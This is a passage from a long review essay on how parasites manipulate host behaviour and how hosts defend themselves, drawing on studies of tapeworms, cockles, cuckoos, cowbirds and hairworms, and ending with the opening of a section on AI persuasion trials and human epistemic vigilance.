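The evidence for the wasp's dependence is strong because the host failed when researchers removed the parasite. No one has shown comparable dependence for behaviour. Weinersmith and Earley (2016) argue in *Better with your parasites?* that animals could behave badly after losing parasites to which they have adapted, which would matter for laboratory studies and for animals that conservationists return to the wild. They add that biologists have hardly studied the idea in parasitic worms. Hafer‐Hahmann also treats it as speculation, although her copepods did shift their baseline activity under selection.

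Fellous and Salvaudon suggest that some human immune disorders might have a similar origin. Intestinal worms dampened our ancestors' immune systems for a very long time, and people in rich countries lost the worms quickly.

A host can also compensate after infection. *Taenia serialis* is a tapeworm whose larvae infect geladas, a kind of monkey. In a population that researchers had followed for nearly two decades, males with signs of recent infection had 65% more of the hormone oestradiol in their blood. They were also far more likely to lose access to females, which meant about 1.5 fewer offspring. Their testosterone did not fall, however, and *Parasite-induced hormonal manipulation associated with severe male reproductive costs* suggests that the males may be compensating, though any compensation did not prevent the large loss of offspring. Nobody infected these monkeys experimentally, so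 males with different hormone levels might have differed in their exposure to the tapeworm.

Evolved dependence on a parasite is easy to confuse with real help from it. Young ground squirrels that lack vitamin B6, for example, gain more weight if they carry certain blood parasites, which apparently supply the vitamin. Fellous and Salvaudon show that even rare help can remove the advantage of resistance. If resistant hosts do 1.2 times as well as susceptible ones in nine generations out of ten, but susceptible hosts do five times as well in the tenth, the advantages nearly cancel. Fitness multiplies across generations, so the average advantage per generation is 1.2^0.9, or about 1.18, for resistance and 5^0.1, or about 1.17, for susceptibility. A biologist who studied the hosts only in ordinary generations would not see why they had not evolved to resist.

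### Behaviour that prevents or fights infection

The best-documented defences work before any manipulation begins. *Behavioral Immunity in Insects* (de Roode and Lefèvre, 2012) collects examples of insects that protect themselves or their relatives through behaviour. Mosquitoes avoid laying eggs in water that contains larvae infected with a fluke. Some leaf-cutter ants switch from daytime to night-time foraging when a day-active fly that lays its eggs in worker ants is present.

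Avoiding parasites can mean giving up good food. Caterpillars of the cotton moth grow better on cotton than on alfalfa, but the moth prefers to lay its eggs on alfalfa, where a parasitic wasp infects fewer of them. Gypsy moth caterpillars avoid leaves with the bodies of caterpillars killed by a virus. They also avoid leaves with uninfected bodies and leaves smeared with molasses, so they seem to respond to a general sign of contamination rather than to the virus itself. Responding to a general sign also works against parasites the species has never met, but it makes the caterpillars reject some safe food.

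Avoidance sometimes fails where it would seem most useful. Two-spotted ladybirds of both sexes did not avoid mates that carried a sexually transmitted mite, and milkweed leaf beetles did not avoid mates that carried a different mite. De Roode and Lefèvre suggest that such parasites may have evolved to be hard to notice. They also warn against treating every benefit as a defence. Monarch butterflies leave contaminated plants behind when they migrate, and infected butterflies fly less well and tend to drop out. But migration may have evolved for other reasons.

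Grooming may remove a parasite that has landed on an insect. Japanese beetle grubs brush and rub off more than 60% of the roundworm larvae that attack them. If the parasite gets inside, some insects can raise their temperature by moving to warm places, as the house flies described earlier did with partial success.

Food can also work as medicine. In the wild, some woolly bear caterpillars prefer toxic plants, or a diet that includes them, to more nutritious plants. In laboratory experiments, such a diet helped them survive parasitic flies but made them grow less efficiently. Infected and uninfected caterpillars both eat this way, so the uninfected ones have the drawback without the benefit, as with the permanent defences modelled above.

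The evidence that these behaviours reduce infection is good, particularly where experimenters measured survival with and without them. But it shows little about how an animal's nervous system would cope if the parasite got in.

### When a defence looks like control

Observers can also mistake a host's own response for manipulation. Jensen and colleagues built a model to show how. In the model, a young fish carries a parasite that it can't remove. The parasite only takes energy, at up to three-quarters of the fish's basic metabolic rate. Each week the fish can adjust three groups of hormones, which control appetite, growth and metabolism, and the model finds the settings that give it the best chance of reaching adulthood.

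In the model, the best response to infection was to eat more, which required the fish to take more risks. Where food was reasonably plentiful, heavily infected fish also grew faster and stored more energy than uninfected ones. More of them died, mainly because predators caught them while they were foraging. The parasite in the model could not manipulate its host, but a biologist who saw large, bold fish that birds often caught might well report manipulation.

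The host's response could still benefit the parasite. A parasite ready to move to a predator had higher transmission the more energy it took from its host. One that was still developing did best by taking a moderate amount, which kept its host alive. So a parasite could evolve to cause the familiar switch from cautious to reckless host behaviour just by taking more energy at the right age. Jensen and colleagues therefore argue that the energy-drain and manipulation explanations can both be true.

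In the model, heavily infected fish also ran a higher risk of death than uninfected ones when food was abundant, because their best strategy was still to eat and grow more. If a host stays bold when it has plenty of food, that is therefore only weak evidence against hunger as the cause. The predictions about growth have some support from sticklebacks with *S. solidus*. In a laboratory with unlimited food, infected fish grew faster and had liver reserves up to 17% heavier than uninfected fish, while studies under natural conditions have found reduced growth.

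If boldness is the host's best response to hunger, biologists can't conclude that a population has evolved to resist control just because its infected members stay cautious. Those hosts may be compensating less well. The model covers only young fish that don't breed, so it doesn't settle any particular case. Jensen and colleagues also regard some manipulations as beyond doubt, such as that of the fungus that makes ants die where its spores can spread. The model is still a good reason to measure the host's survival and reproduction as well as its behaviour.

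### Why a colony may let a worker die

Social insects also have defences that no solitary animal has. *Behavioural defences against parasites across host social structures* (2023) points out that such defences can come from the infected animal or from its uninfected companions, and insect colonies have both kinds.

The best-measured case is the termite *Coptotermes formosanus*, which often meets fungi that infect through the skin. These termites groom contaminated nestmates more than clean ones, apparently because they can smell the spores. Grooming can remove over 80% of the spores, which the termites swallow, and their guts seem to stop the spores from growing. The termites also often attack and eat nestmates that experimenters have contaminated. Honeybees similarly remove diseased larvae from the nest before an infection spreads.

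Wood ants protect their nests by bringing in pieces of conifer resin. In experiments, adult ants and larvae infected with a bacterium or a fungus survived better with resin than without it. In the field, ants strongly preferred resin to twigs and stones, whether or not they were infected. Honeybees also use resin, and de Roode and Lefèvre take the separate evolution of resin use in several lineages as strong evidence that it is an adaptation against disease.

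Jensen and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Jürgen Heinze and Bartosz Walter, who found that dying ant workers left their nests and died alone. A fungus might benefit from this if its spores spread better outside. But uninfected ants whose lives the researchers had shortened with carbon dioxide also left. Leaving is therefore more likely to be an adaptation that keeps workers from infecting their relatives than manipulation by the fungus.

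Workers in many species rarely or never breed, so their genes spread mainly through the relatives they help to raise. Suppose a worker carries a fungus that would kill her and three nestmates. If the others kill her early, the colony loses one worker instead of four. A defence that only restored her normal behaviour would save at most one worker. It might save none, since she would still be infected and might stay in the nest and spread the fungus. Selection on the colony would then favour grooming, exclusion and killing over protecting workers' brains.

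This reasoning depends on the parasite spreading between nestmates. A worm that has to be eaten by a bird can't spread this way, so killing the infected ant would protect no other ants, and the colony would have little reason to defend her at all. None of these experiments compared what a colony gains from resisting manipulation with what it gains from removing infected workers.

### Brood parasites and the eggs they leave

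Cuckoos and cowbirds are brood parasites, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the owners to raise the young. They influence their hosts only through sight and hearing. A chick might, for example, beg like a whole brood or exaggerate the signals that make parents bring food. *How do parasites and predators choose their victim?* suggests that chicks could use such signals to turn even poor foster parents into good ones.

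Biologists have more direct evidence of defence in the arms race between brood parasites and their hosts than in any other, partly because it is easy to test: an experimenter puts a foreign or artificial egg in a nest and sees whether the owner removes it. *Which egg features predict egg rejection responses in American robins?* reports that American robins living alongside cowbirds reject about 100% of natural cowbird eggs. *Defense behavior of two closely related but geographically distant host species* reports that in China, great reed warblers rejected a blue model egg in 92.6% of nests and Oriental reed warblers in 65.5%. These birds clearly have an effective defence, although a bright blue model may be easier to spot than a real cuckoo's egg.

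Hosts can reject foreign eggs even where parasitism is rare. *Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection* describes azure-winged magpies that rejected a foreign egg in 28 of 31 nests, although the researchers found no naturally parasitised nests at the site. The birds rejected the egg in 13 of 16 nests before the cuckoos arrived for the season and in all 15 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. They don't seem to wait for signs of danger before defending themselves.

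When hosts reject foreign eggs, selection favours cuckoos whose eggs look like the host's, and good imitations in turn favour hosts whose eggs are hard to imitate. One defence is an individual signature, where each female lays eggs with her own colour and pattern. If the females in a population lay ten equally common types of egg, a cuckoo that lays one type and chooses nests at random will match only one nest in ten. If that type becomes common among cuckoos, hosts that lay the other nine gain an advantage. A female's eggs also have to look alike within a clutch, or she can't tell a cuckoo's egg from her own. These signatures are visible and measurable, unlike the neural signatures that Del Giudice proposed.

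Recognition is not perfect, and a bird that tries to remove a foreign egg may throw out its own. Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022), in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, mention this risk, which is greatest when the two kinds of egg look alike. They also note that Baltimore orioles often damage their own eggs while removing a cowbird's. Let P now be the proportion of nests with a foreign egg, h the chance that the host removes it, and b the number of chicks this saves. Let f be the chance that a host with no foreign egg removes one of its own. Rejection pays when

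P × h × b > (1 − P) × f.

If hosts remove 80% of foreign eggs, save two chicks each time and make a mistake in 10% of clean nests, rejection is worthwhile only when more than about 6% of nests contain a foreign egg. Below that, mistakes lose more chicks than rejection saves. Better signatures lower the threshold by making mistakes rarer. The rate of parasitism on a species may also be above the threshold in one year and below it in another. Among the dark-eyed juncos that Turner and colleagues studied in Virginia, cowbirds parasitized more than 20% of nests in some years and almost none in others.

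These costs differ between species. *Egg rejection in blackbirds Turdus merula* found no sign that blackbirds lost eggs through mistakes or damage. The birds were far more likely to remove another species' egg than another blackbird's, which suggests that they make few errors when the difference is large. A bird that keeps a foreign egg hasn't necessarily been fooled. Ruiz-Raya, Soler and colleagues (2015) explain in *Could a Factor That Does Not Affect Egg Recognition Influence the Decision* that a bird may recognise the egg as foreign but leave it there when parasitism is unlikely or removal is risky, for instance because the egg is heavy.

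### Retaliation against hosts that reject

Most cowbird hosts accept eggs that look nothing like their own. Some may not have had time to evolve a defence, and others may lose too many of their own eggs by mistake when they try to reject the cowbird's. A third explanation, the mafia hypothesis, is that cowbirds destroy the nests of hosts that reject their eggs.

Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, tested this on 182 nests of prothonotary warblers in Illinois. The warblers used nest boxes on greased poles, which kept out most other predators. This species accepts cowbird eggs, so the researchers removed the cowbird eggs from some nests and left them in others. They also controlled whether cowbirds could get into the boxes.

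| Nest | Could cowbirds enter? | Number | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowbird egg removed | Yes | 46 | 56% |
| Never had a cowbird egg | Yes | 72 | 20% |
| Cowbird egg left in place | Yes | 32 | 6% |
| Cowbird egg removed | Not after incubation began | 16 | 0% |
| Never accessible to cowbirds | No | 16 | 0% |

The losses stopped when the researchers shut cowbirds out (last two rows), so cowbirds very likely destroyed the nests. Not every attack was retaliation, because cowbirds also destroyed some nests that had never contained their eggs (second row). This forces the owners to start again and gives the cowbirds another chance to lay, which biologists call farming. Farming could explain some of the attacks in the first row, since those nests no longer held a cowbird egg either, but hardly all of them.

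The attacks benefited the cowbirds, which laid in 85% of the replacement nests that the warblers built after an attack, compared with 36% of other nests at the same time. Nests produced 60% fewer warblers when the researchers removed the cowbird egg than when they left it. Accepting the egg was therefore the better choice for this population, at least within a single nesting attempt.

It won't be the better choice everywhere. Let R be the number of its own chicks that a host raises after removing the egg if nothing attacks the nest, A the number it raises if it accepts the egg, and q the chance of retaliation. Ignoring replacement nests, the host should reject when

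(1 − q) × R > A.

Retaliation can deter a host from rejecting a parasite only if the host keeps something by accepting it. Suppose that rejection is worth R to the host if the parasite doesn't retaliate and nothing if it does, and that acceptance is worth A. If R is 4 and A is 3, a 25% chance of retaliation is enough to make acceptance equally good. If A is only 0.3, the chance would have to be more than 92%.

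In Turner and colleagues' 22-year study of juncos, only 5 of the 46 nests that kept a cowbird egg fledged any juncos, so the birds had little to lose by rejecting one. Nests from which researchers removed the egg did better (p = 0.03), and about as well as nests that never had one. This is the opposite of what the mafia hypothesis predicts, but the evidence is weaker than that from the warbler experiment because the researchers removed eggs when it was convenient, not at random. Cowbirds reached the area only in the 1960s, and Turner and colleagues suggest that retaliation may be local or limited to certain females.

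The evidence from cuckoos is also mixed. A 1995 experiment found that magpie nests suffered more attacks after researchers removed a great spotted cuckoo's egg. *Great spotted cuckoo nestlings have no antipredatory effect* reports no retaliation when other researchers replaced newly hatched cuckoos with magpie chicks. In one Spanish population, magpies reject only about 5% of natural cuckoo eggs, although cuckoos use between 16% and 66% of nests depending on the year. The threat of retaliation alone probably can't explain this acceptance. *An experimental test of host's life history traits modulation* reports that magpie chicks rarely survive in nests with a cuckoo, so by the inequality above these magpies have little reason to accept the eggs.

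In models, retaliation by parasites can become common and then decline. In the simulations of *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites*, retaliating parasites were most common when hosts rejected eggs at first and accepted them after an attack. As more hosts accepted eggs from the start, retaliation brought less benefit, and parasites that didn't retaliate increased again. *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* describes earlier models in which retaliation spreads when many hosts reject eggs. If real populations go through such cycles, studies at different places and times should get different results, but they would also do so if retaliation were simply rare.

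Hairworms can seem to punish resistance too, since crickets that don't take their worm to water end up castrated. For *Water-seeking behavior in insects harboring hairworms*, Biron, Ponton and colleagues (2005) caught infected crickets on their way to a pool in southern France. They put 72 in water, where the worms left them, and kept 46 away from it. The researchers had denied the second group the chance to jump, so those crickets weren't resisting.

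Of the 44 females that released their worms, 10 later had eggs or well-developed ovaries. None of the 22 females kept from water did, and the worm went on filling their bodies, sometimes even after it had died. But every infected male was castrated whether or not he reached water, and males that released their worms lived only 12 days on average, half as long as those that kept them. The benefit was small even for females. In a second group of 27 females that had released their worms and survived the summer, only two laid eggs, compared with 12 of 24 uninfected females.

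Biron and colleagues concluded that the crickets' jump is manipulation rather than a bargain that benefits both sides. An infected male has nothing left to gain by resisting, while a female might do slightly better by jumping, if she doesn't drown and no fish eats her. The damage comes from the worm's growth, and there is no evidence that the worm further harms a cricket for staying on land.

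## Measurements of what manipulation costs and how often it misfires

Manipulation can also harm the parasite. A hairworm needs energy to make whatever it uses to change its cricket's behaviour, and that energy could have gone into eggs. This is a production cost, which a parasite bears to change its host at all. If a fish then swallows the cricket before the worm gets out, the worm may die too. That risk is a consequence cost, which depends on what happens to the host afterwards. Either cost could keep manipulation weak even if hosts never evolved resistance.

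### When manipulation pays despite the wrong predators

Most consequence costs come from dead-end hosts. A fish that is easier for a heron to catch is often easier for a perch to catch as well. In 2009, Geoff Parker and colleagues modelled when a parasite that exposes its host to both kinds of predator can still gain from it. In a simplified form, suppose that suitable predators catch the host at rate g, dead-end predators catch it at rate d, and other causes kill it at rate u. If these rates stay constant, a worm that is ready to change hosts reaches a suitable predator with probability

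g / (g + d + u).

Manipulation changes g to g′ and d to d′, and producing it costs the worm a share k of its offspring. It pays when

(1 − k) × g′ / (g′ + d′ + u) > g / (g + d + u).

The result depends heavily on u, the rate at which hosts die from causes other than predators. If u is zero and suitable and unsuitable predators catch equally many hosts, half of the worms succeed. Tripling both predation rates leaves that proportion unchanged, so manipulation is a net loss if it takes even a little of the worm's resources to produce. If other causes instead kill eight times as many hosts as suitable predators do, one worm in ten succeeds without manipulation. If manipulation then triples g and raises d tenfold, one in seven succeeds. The worm gains even though manipulation helps the wrong predators far more than the right ones, because most of the extra worms that the wrong predators eat would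 have died anyway.

Parker and colleagues also considered hosts with a fixed lifespan. If nearly all the worms die because their host reaches the end of its life, manipulation can evolve whenever it brings more worms to the right predator, no matter how many it sends to the wrong one.

### Cockles that cannot dig

Mouritsen and Poulin (2003), in *Parasite-induced trophic facilitation exploited by a non-host predator*, made the first field estimate of how many parasites end up in the wrong predator. They studied *Curtuteria australis*, a fluke whose larvae settle in the foot of the New Zealand cockle, the muscle it digs with. A heavily infected cockle can't bury itself, so it lies on the sand, where the fluke's definitive hosts, oystercatchers and other shorebirds, can easily find it. But at high tide, a fish bites pieces off the exposed feet. The cockle can regrow the tissue, but the larvae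 in the missing piece die.

On a sand flat in Otago Harbour, 83% of the cockles on the surface had fresh bites, compared with 14% of the buried ones. The bites on surface cockles also removed about four times as much of the foot. To estimate how many larvae the fish had taken, Mouritsen and Poulin had to allow for crowding, because larvae are about four times as dense near the tip of the foot, where the fish usually bite. They divided the number of remaining larvae by

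1 − (0.806 × T + 0.194 × B),

where T is the missing share of the tip and B the missing share of the rest. A cockle with 100 larvae that had lost half of its tip would therefore have started with about 168. By this estimate, surface cockles had carried clearly more larvae than buried ones before the fish fed on them. Afterwards, the two groups no longer differed detectably.

Some cockles might have been on the surface because fish had already bitten their feet. But surface cockles with intact feet also carried more larvae than buried ones, so the bites can't be the whole explanation.

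The table shows the estimated fates of larvae with and without manipulation. The fish took 17.1% of the larvae in surface cockles, which accounts for most of the dead-end deaths in the first row.

| | Reach a bird | Die in a dead-end host | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| With manipulation | 2.5% | 20.8% | 76.7% |
| Without manipulation | 0.4% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

Manipulation lowers the share of eaten larvae that end up in a bird from a third to about a ninth, but about six times as many larvae reach a bird. If the larvae in the last column eventually die with their cockles, manipulation is well worth the losses. It would break even if it reduced the number of offspring the fluke produced by 84%.

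If those larvae can wait for another chance, the losses to fish matter more. If the percentages are treated as rates over equal periods, the condition above (with no production cost) holds only when other causes kill more than about 3% of the larvae in each period. Manipulation could therefore be a net loss for the parasite where cockles rarely die of anything else.

Mouritsen and Poulin reached a similar conclusion by considering what the birds eat. On their sand flat, only about one cockle in 85 lay fully exposed. Birds that live mainly on cockles would have to dig up most of them, so larvae in buried cockles would reach birds anyway, without the risk from fish, and selection should work against manipulation. If the birds mostly eat other prey and take exposed cockles as an easy extra, manipulation is risky but can greatly improve the larvae's chances of reaching a bird. Both feeding habits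 occur in the wild, so the same manipulation may help the fluke on one shore and harm it on another.

### How large the effects are

Most manipulations are far less dramatic than a cricket's jump into water. In a 1994 meta-analysis, Poulin found mostly small changes in behaviour. In a 2026 meta-analysis, Hafer‐Hahmann found an average change of about half a standard deviation in hosts that researchers had infected. If behaviour scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen infected animal would show more of the changed behaviour than a randomly chosen uninfected one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if infection had no effect.

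A moderate change in behaviour can have a large effect on predation. In 1996, Kevin Lafferty and Kimo Morris reported that California killifish with flukes behaved conspicuously about four times as often as uninfected fish. In a field experiment, birds caught the infected fish about thirty times as often, possibly because a bird picks a single fish out of many, so the most conspicuous ones may attract nearly all the attacks.

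The killifish are exceptional, though. Predators usually take about 25 to 35% more manipulated prey than unmanipulated prey, so a much smaller loss would cancel the benefit to the parasite. Suppose that suitable and dead-end predators catch equal numbers of hosts, and that other causes kill as many as both kinds of predator combined. If manipulation makes the host 30% easier for both kinds to catch, the worm's chance of reaching a suitable predator rises from 25% to about 28%. A 12% loss from producing the manipulation would cancel that gain.

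### Sticklebacks that are less afraid of perch

Svensson and colleagues tested whether sticklebacks infected with the tapeworm *S. solidus* lose their fear of only birds or of predators in general. They added water from a container that had held a perch, a dead-end host for the tapeworm, and timed how long each of 40 sticklebacks kept its back spines raised, a sign of alarm. Uninfected fish kept their spines up much longer when they smelled perch. Infected fish reacted less to the smell, and they kept their spines up for a shorter time even in clean water. They seem to have been less fearful in general, which would make them easier prey for perch too.

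The worm may still reach birds more often than it reaches perch if infected fish stay close to shore. Near Kalmar, where Svensson and colleagues caught their fish, gulls hunt sticklebacks there, while large perch and cod probably rarely feed in such shallow water. At the beach, 71% of sticklebacks were infected, which doesn't by itself show that the worm attracts fish there. But if the fish had picked up worms independently, about half of the infected ones should have had several at that rate, and only 11 of the 117 did. This would make sense if infection is uncommon in the whole population and infected fish gather near the beach. The evidence is indirect, because it assumes that one worm doesn't make a second infection less likely.

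Some manipulations are more precise. Thomas, Poulin and Brodeur (2010), in *Host manipulation by parasites: a multidimensional phenomenon*, cite gammarids infected with *Polymorphus minutus*, a spiny-headed worm that needs to reach a water bird. Infected gammarids swim away up to 35% faster than uninfected ones when a predatory crustacean that can't host the worm threatens them.

Other changes may not increase transmission. A related worm shows through its gammarid's shell as an orange spot. To test whether the colour made trout more likely to eat the gammarids, researchers painted spots on uninfected ones and covered the spots on infected ones with brown paint. They found no evidence that it did.

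### What it takes to produce a manipulation

Biologists have assumed production costs more often than they have measured them. In 2010, Thomas, Poulin and Brodeur complained that researchers had found speculating more attractive than collecting data. Perrot-Minnot and colleagues wrote in 2024 that experiments had still not demonstrated the physiological costs.

*How much energy should manipulative parasites leave to their hosts* (Maure, Brodeur and colleagues, 2013) provides indirect evidence that manipulating a host may leave a parasite with fewer eggs. The parasite is a wasp whose larva feeds inside a ladybird, then crawls out and spins a cocoon between the ladybird's legs. The ladybird, partly paralysed but alive, protects the cocoon from predators. Wasps whose ladybirds survived longer on guard had fewer eggs, after allowing for differences in body size and development time. A larva that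 leaves its guard enough food to stay alive may therefore have less for its own eggs. The relationship was fairly loose, explaining about 22% of the variation, and at the time Maure and colleagues knew of no other case that supported this kind of trade-off.

They also cite a trade-off in *Pomphorhynchus laevis*, the worm with the orange spot. Worms that developed quickly did not change their gammarid's behaviour when they became infective, while slower ones did. The worm may be unable to maximise both growth and manipulation.

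Rigaud, Balourdet and Bauer (2023), in *Time-course of antipredator behavioral changes induced by the helminth Pomphorhynchus laevis*, followed the same worm through its development in experimentally infected gammarids. Like the tapeworm in its copepod, the worm at first protects its host, by making it hide more. This protection began late in the roughly two months the worm needs to become infective. Rigaud and colleagues suggest that earlier protection would do more harm than good, since an older experiment had found that gammarids eat less while the worm protects them. A host that hid for two months might starve, and the worm would die with it. Protection could also start late because a very young worm is too small to affect its host.

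The worm's switch to exposing its host was also incomplete. Once the worm became infective, gammarids used shelters less, as expected, but they became less active instead of more. A less active gammarid is probably harder for a fish to notice, so the drop in activity may partly offset the added exposure from leaving shelter.

The strongest evidence that manipulation doesn't take a lot of resources to produce comes from Hafer‐Hahmann's selected tapeworms, which evolved different strengths of manipulation without an obvious drawback. The experiment lasted only three generations in a laboratory, so it could have missed a small drawback, or one that appears only when food is scarce. The missing measurements are also needed to test Del Giudice's theory that hosts can evolve signals that take a lot of resources to imitate, because it predicts that small parasites need a lot of resources to produce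 manipulation.

A gypsy moth virus offers a better way to measure the burden of manipulation. Infected caterpillars climb to the top of a tree, die there and release virus particles. When researchers deleted a single gene from the virus, infected caterpillars no longer climbed. Maure and colleagues propose using this system to measure how much energy the host needs to climb. Comparing how fast the virus multiplies with and without the gene would also help show the burden the gene places on the virus.

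Parasites might reduce production costs by provoking a response that the host already has. For example, a parasite that makes reproduction take more energy could cause its host to forage more, which also exposes it to predators. Dubois, Thomas and Brodeur (2013), in *When should a trophically transmitted parasite exploit host compensatory responses?*, modelled this strategy. If provoking the response costs the parasite a share C of its reproduction and a share A of predators are suitable, the host's risk of predation has to rise by more than

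C / A.

If the cost is 5% and half of the predators are suitable, the risk of predation has to rise by more than 10 percentage points, or by more than 50 if only one predator in ten is suitable. Selection on the host favours the response only while the extra offspring outweigh the extra danger, so the strategy works best for the parasite when the response raises predation by a moderate amount.

### Killing the worm and keeping the host

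A manipulation that lasts without further effort would also take fewer resources. A worm that can change the host's nervous system permanently uses resources for this only once, while one that has to release a substance continuously keeps using them for as long as it waits for a predator.

Perrot-Minnot and colleagues tested which of these applies to *Polymorphus minutus* by aiming a blue laser at the worms through the shells of living gammarids. The laser killed 84 of the 110 worms they targeted. To control for the laser's side effects, they used gammarids whose worms had survived. They couldn't use uninfected gammarids because the laser badly injured the animals if it didn't hit a worm.

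One and two months after the treatment, gammarids with dead worms still moved up towards the surface, where birds feed, as much as those with living worms. After one month, they also swam less than uninfected gammarids. But their brain lactate and the activity of an immune enzyme had returned to the levels of uninfected gammarids. Earlier work had suggested that lactate causes the upward movement. Lactate might still start the movement, but high levels don't seem necessary to maintain it.

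So at least one useful part of the manipulation continues after the parasite dies. This could be a strategy that takes few of the worm's resources, or lasting damage that happens to help the worm. Because the gammarids were infected in the wild, those that already spent more time near the surface may also have been more likely to catch the worm, in which case killing it would not change their behaviour. Repeating the experiment with gammarids tested before being infected in the laboratory would rule this out.

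### Free riders and sabotage

Parasites that share a host usually travel to the next one together, even if only some of them caused the manipulation. Leung and colleagues (2010) explain that in the cockle, only larvae near the tip of the foot prevent digging. Larvae at the base benefit equally from the birds but are safe from the fish. Similarly, the larvae of a fluke that infects gammarids manipulate the host from inside its head, where the immune system is more likely to kill them than it is to kill larvae in the abdomen.

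Vickery and Poulin (2010) modelled whether such free riders would displace manipulators. In a minimal version of the problem, each manipulator raises the chance of reaching a bird by b for every parasite in the host, including itself, and lowers its own chance by c. With n parasites whose average relatedness is r, manipulation spreads if

b + r × (n − 1) × b > c.

Suppose a cockle holds 300 larvae, b is 0.01 percentage points and c is 1 point. A larva among strangers loses a hundred times as much as it gains. Manipulation spreads only if r is above about one third, between the values for half-siblings and full siblings. Flukes multiply asexually in the snail they infect before the cockle, so some of the larvae in a cockle may be genetically identical, which would raise r. Vickery and Poulin also included competition among parasites in the same host. If larvae that arrive together then compete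 for space or food, the benefit of bringing others along is smaller.

Free riders are a minority in the cockles. The tip makes up about 45% of the foot's area and is about four times as crowded as the rest, so roughly three quarters of the larvae are in the tip, where they prevent the cockle from digging.

Parasites in the same host can also have opposing interests. A young *S. solidus* needs its copepod to keep still, while an infective one needs a fish to eat the copepod. When Hafer and Milinski infected copepods with worms of different ages, the copepods behaved as though the young worm were absent, which means the older one had suppressed its manipulation. Two infective worms strengthened each other's effect.

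In *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites reveals the mechanism*, Hafer and Milinski looked for the same conflict in sticklebacks. They infected some fish twice, 31 days apart, and dipped a model heron's head into the water while the fish were feeding. If the younger worm protected itself, a fish with both worms should have been no bolder than a fish with only the older one. But the fish with two worms were bolder, eating more after the attack at some ages and starting to feed again sooner in the last round of tests. Manipulation is a poor explanation, because a young worm gains nothing by helping a heron catch its host too early. Hunger is a better one, because two worms take more energy than one.

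A second experiment, with fish that were either starved or full, is less convincing. As the hunger explanation predicts, infection didn't make the full fish bolder. But it didn't make the starved fish bolder either, so the experiment couldn't show whether feeding removes the effect. Svensson and colleagues found that infected sticklebacks took more risks for food even when they had just eaten. However, only 7 of their 50 fish were uninfected, and the hungry group was starved for one day, compared with three in Hafer and Milinski's experiment.

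The experiment with two worms is still difficult to reconcile with active manipulation of sticklebacks. If hunger explains the fish's boldness, their weak fear of perch is an ordinary effect of feeding a large parasite rather than an error in the worm's manipulation, and under the stricter definition it doesn't count as manipulation.

### Competition among gut microbes

Free riding should be an even greater problem for bacteria, because they multiply inside the host. Katerina Johnson and Kevin Foster argued in 2018 that this makes manipulation by gut microbes unlikely. A bacterium that uses energy to change its host's behaviour grows more slowly than a mutant that doesn't. Both benefit equally from the changed behaviour, so the mutant's descendants should take over.

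Mutants that don't manipulate can displace manipulators even when manipulation takes few resources to produce. If manipulators start as half of a population and produce 1% fewer descendants per generation, they make up 27% after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. A bacterium that divides several times a day goes through 500 generations in months. A tapeworm larva doesn't multiply in its copepod, so its own mutants can't outcompete it in this way.

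Gut microbes could still affect behaviour in other ways if this argument is right. A bacterium may release a substance because doing so helps it grow, and the host's brain may respond to it. This uses no extra resources, so competition won't eliminate it. Animals raised without gut bacteria may also behave unusually because their species has evolved to depend on substances that the bacteria normally supply. Neither explanation requires the bacteria to gain anything from the behaviour.

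### Whether biologists have exaggerated manipulation

In 2020, the parasitologist Jean-François Doherty argued that biologists and journalists had exaggerated parasites' manipulation of their hosts. He pointed to the growing use of science-fiction language and suggested that repeating it had made some fictional claims look like established facts. His examples included *Toxoplasma* and hairworms.

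Thomas, Poulin and Brodeur describe how a cricket infected with a hairworm ends up in water. The cricket first moves about erratically, which makes it more likely to come across water, but it doesn't go in. It enters the water about a week later, when the worm is mature. This sequence is less remarkable than the one in popular accounts, where the worm steers the cricket to a pond. The worm still changes the cricket's behaviour to its own advantage, but the cricket doesn't need to know where the pond is.

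Doherty's criticism is strongest on the size and precision of manipulation. The average change is modest, and studies with dramatic results are more likely to be published. But exaggerated language doesn't show that the underlying results are wrong. Hunger or general illness can't easily explain why Hafer‐Hahmann's tapeworms responded to selection, or why caterpillars stopped climbing when their virus lacked one gene. *Comparing mechanisms of host manipulation* found that most of the parasites it covered act on nerves, hormones or links between the brain and the immune system, rather than only draining their host's energy. That comparison includes only parasites that biologists chose to study, so it is weak evidence of how common manipulation is among parasites in general. Heil (2016), in *Host Manipulation by Parasites: Cases, Patterns, and Remaining Doubts*, notes that how common it is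 remains disputed.

Field evidence that manipulation helps parasites reach their next host is also scarce. The killifish experiment is one of the few clear cases. *S. solidus* in sticklebacks is one of the most thoroughly studied examples of manipulation, but Svensson and colleagues knew of no field study showing that birds' attacks succeeded more often on infected fish.

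## Controlled trials of AI persuasion and of people's defences against it

People may already have good enough defences against AI influence. *Epistemic vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) proposes that humans have mental mechanisms for judging what others tell them, which keep communication worthwhile even though some of it is misleading. A person who uses these mechanisms is like an infected host that resists the parasite's manipulation.

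Sperber and his co-authors see speakers' honesty as a bigger problem than their competence. A speaker's interests often overlap with a listener's but rarely match them exactly, so speakers sometimes gain by deceiving. Listeners need to learn from others without being easy to exploit, so selection and experience should favour those who can tell good information from bad. Some of the evidence comes from young children, who by about age four prefer to learn from a person who has been right before.

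Hugo Mercier, one of the co-authors, argued in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* that mass persuasion mostly fails because people are vigilant. In his view, propaganda and advertising work mainly on people who already agree or have no strong view. Research on election campaigns also finds small effects. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) give a realistic estimate of less than one percentage point for the effect of political advertising on vote choices.

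But small effects don't prove vigilance, because a voter who ignores an advertisement hasn't judged it. Vigilance also developed among human speakers, who can produce only a limited number of arguments in a few minutes, so it may not work as well against AI. Trials of AI persuasion bear on both objections because researchers pay participants to attend to an AI that rarely runs out of arguments.

### How far a conversation moves people

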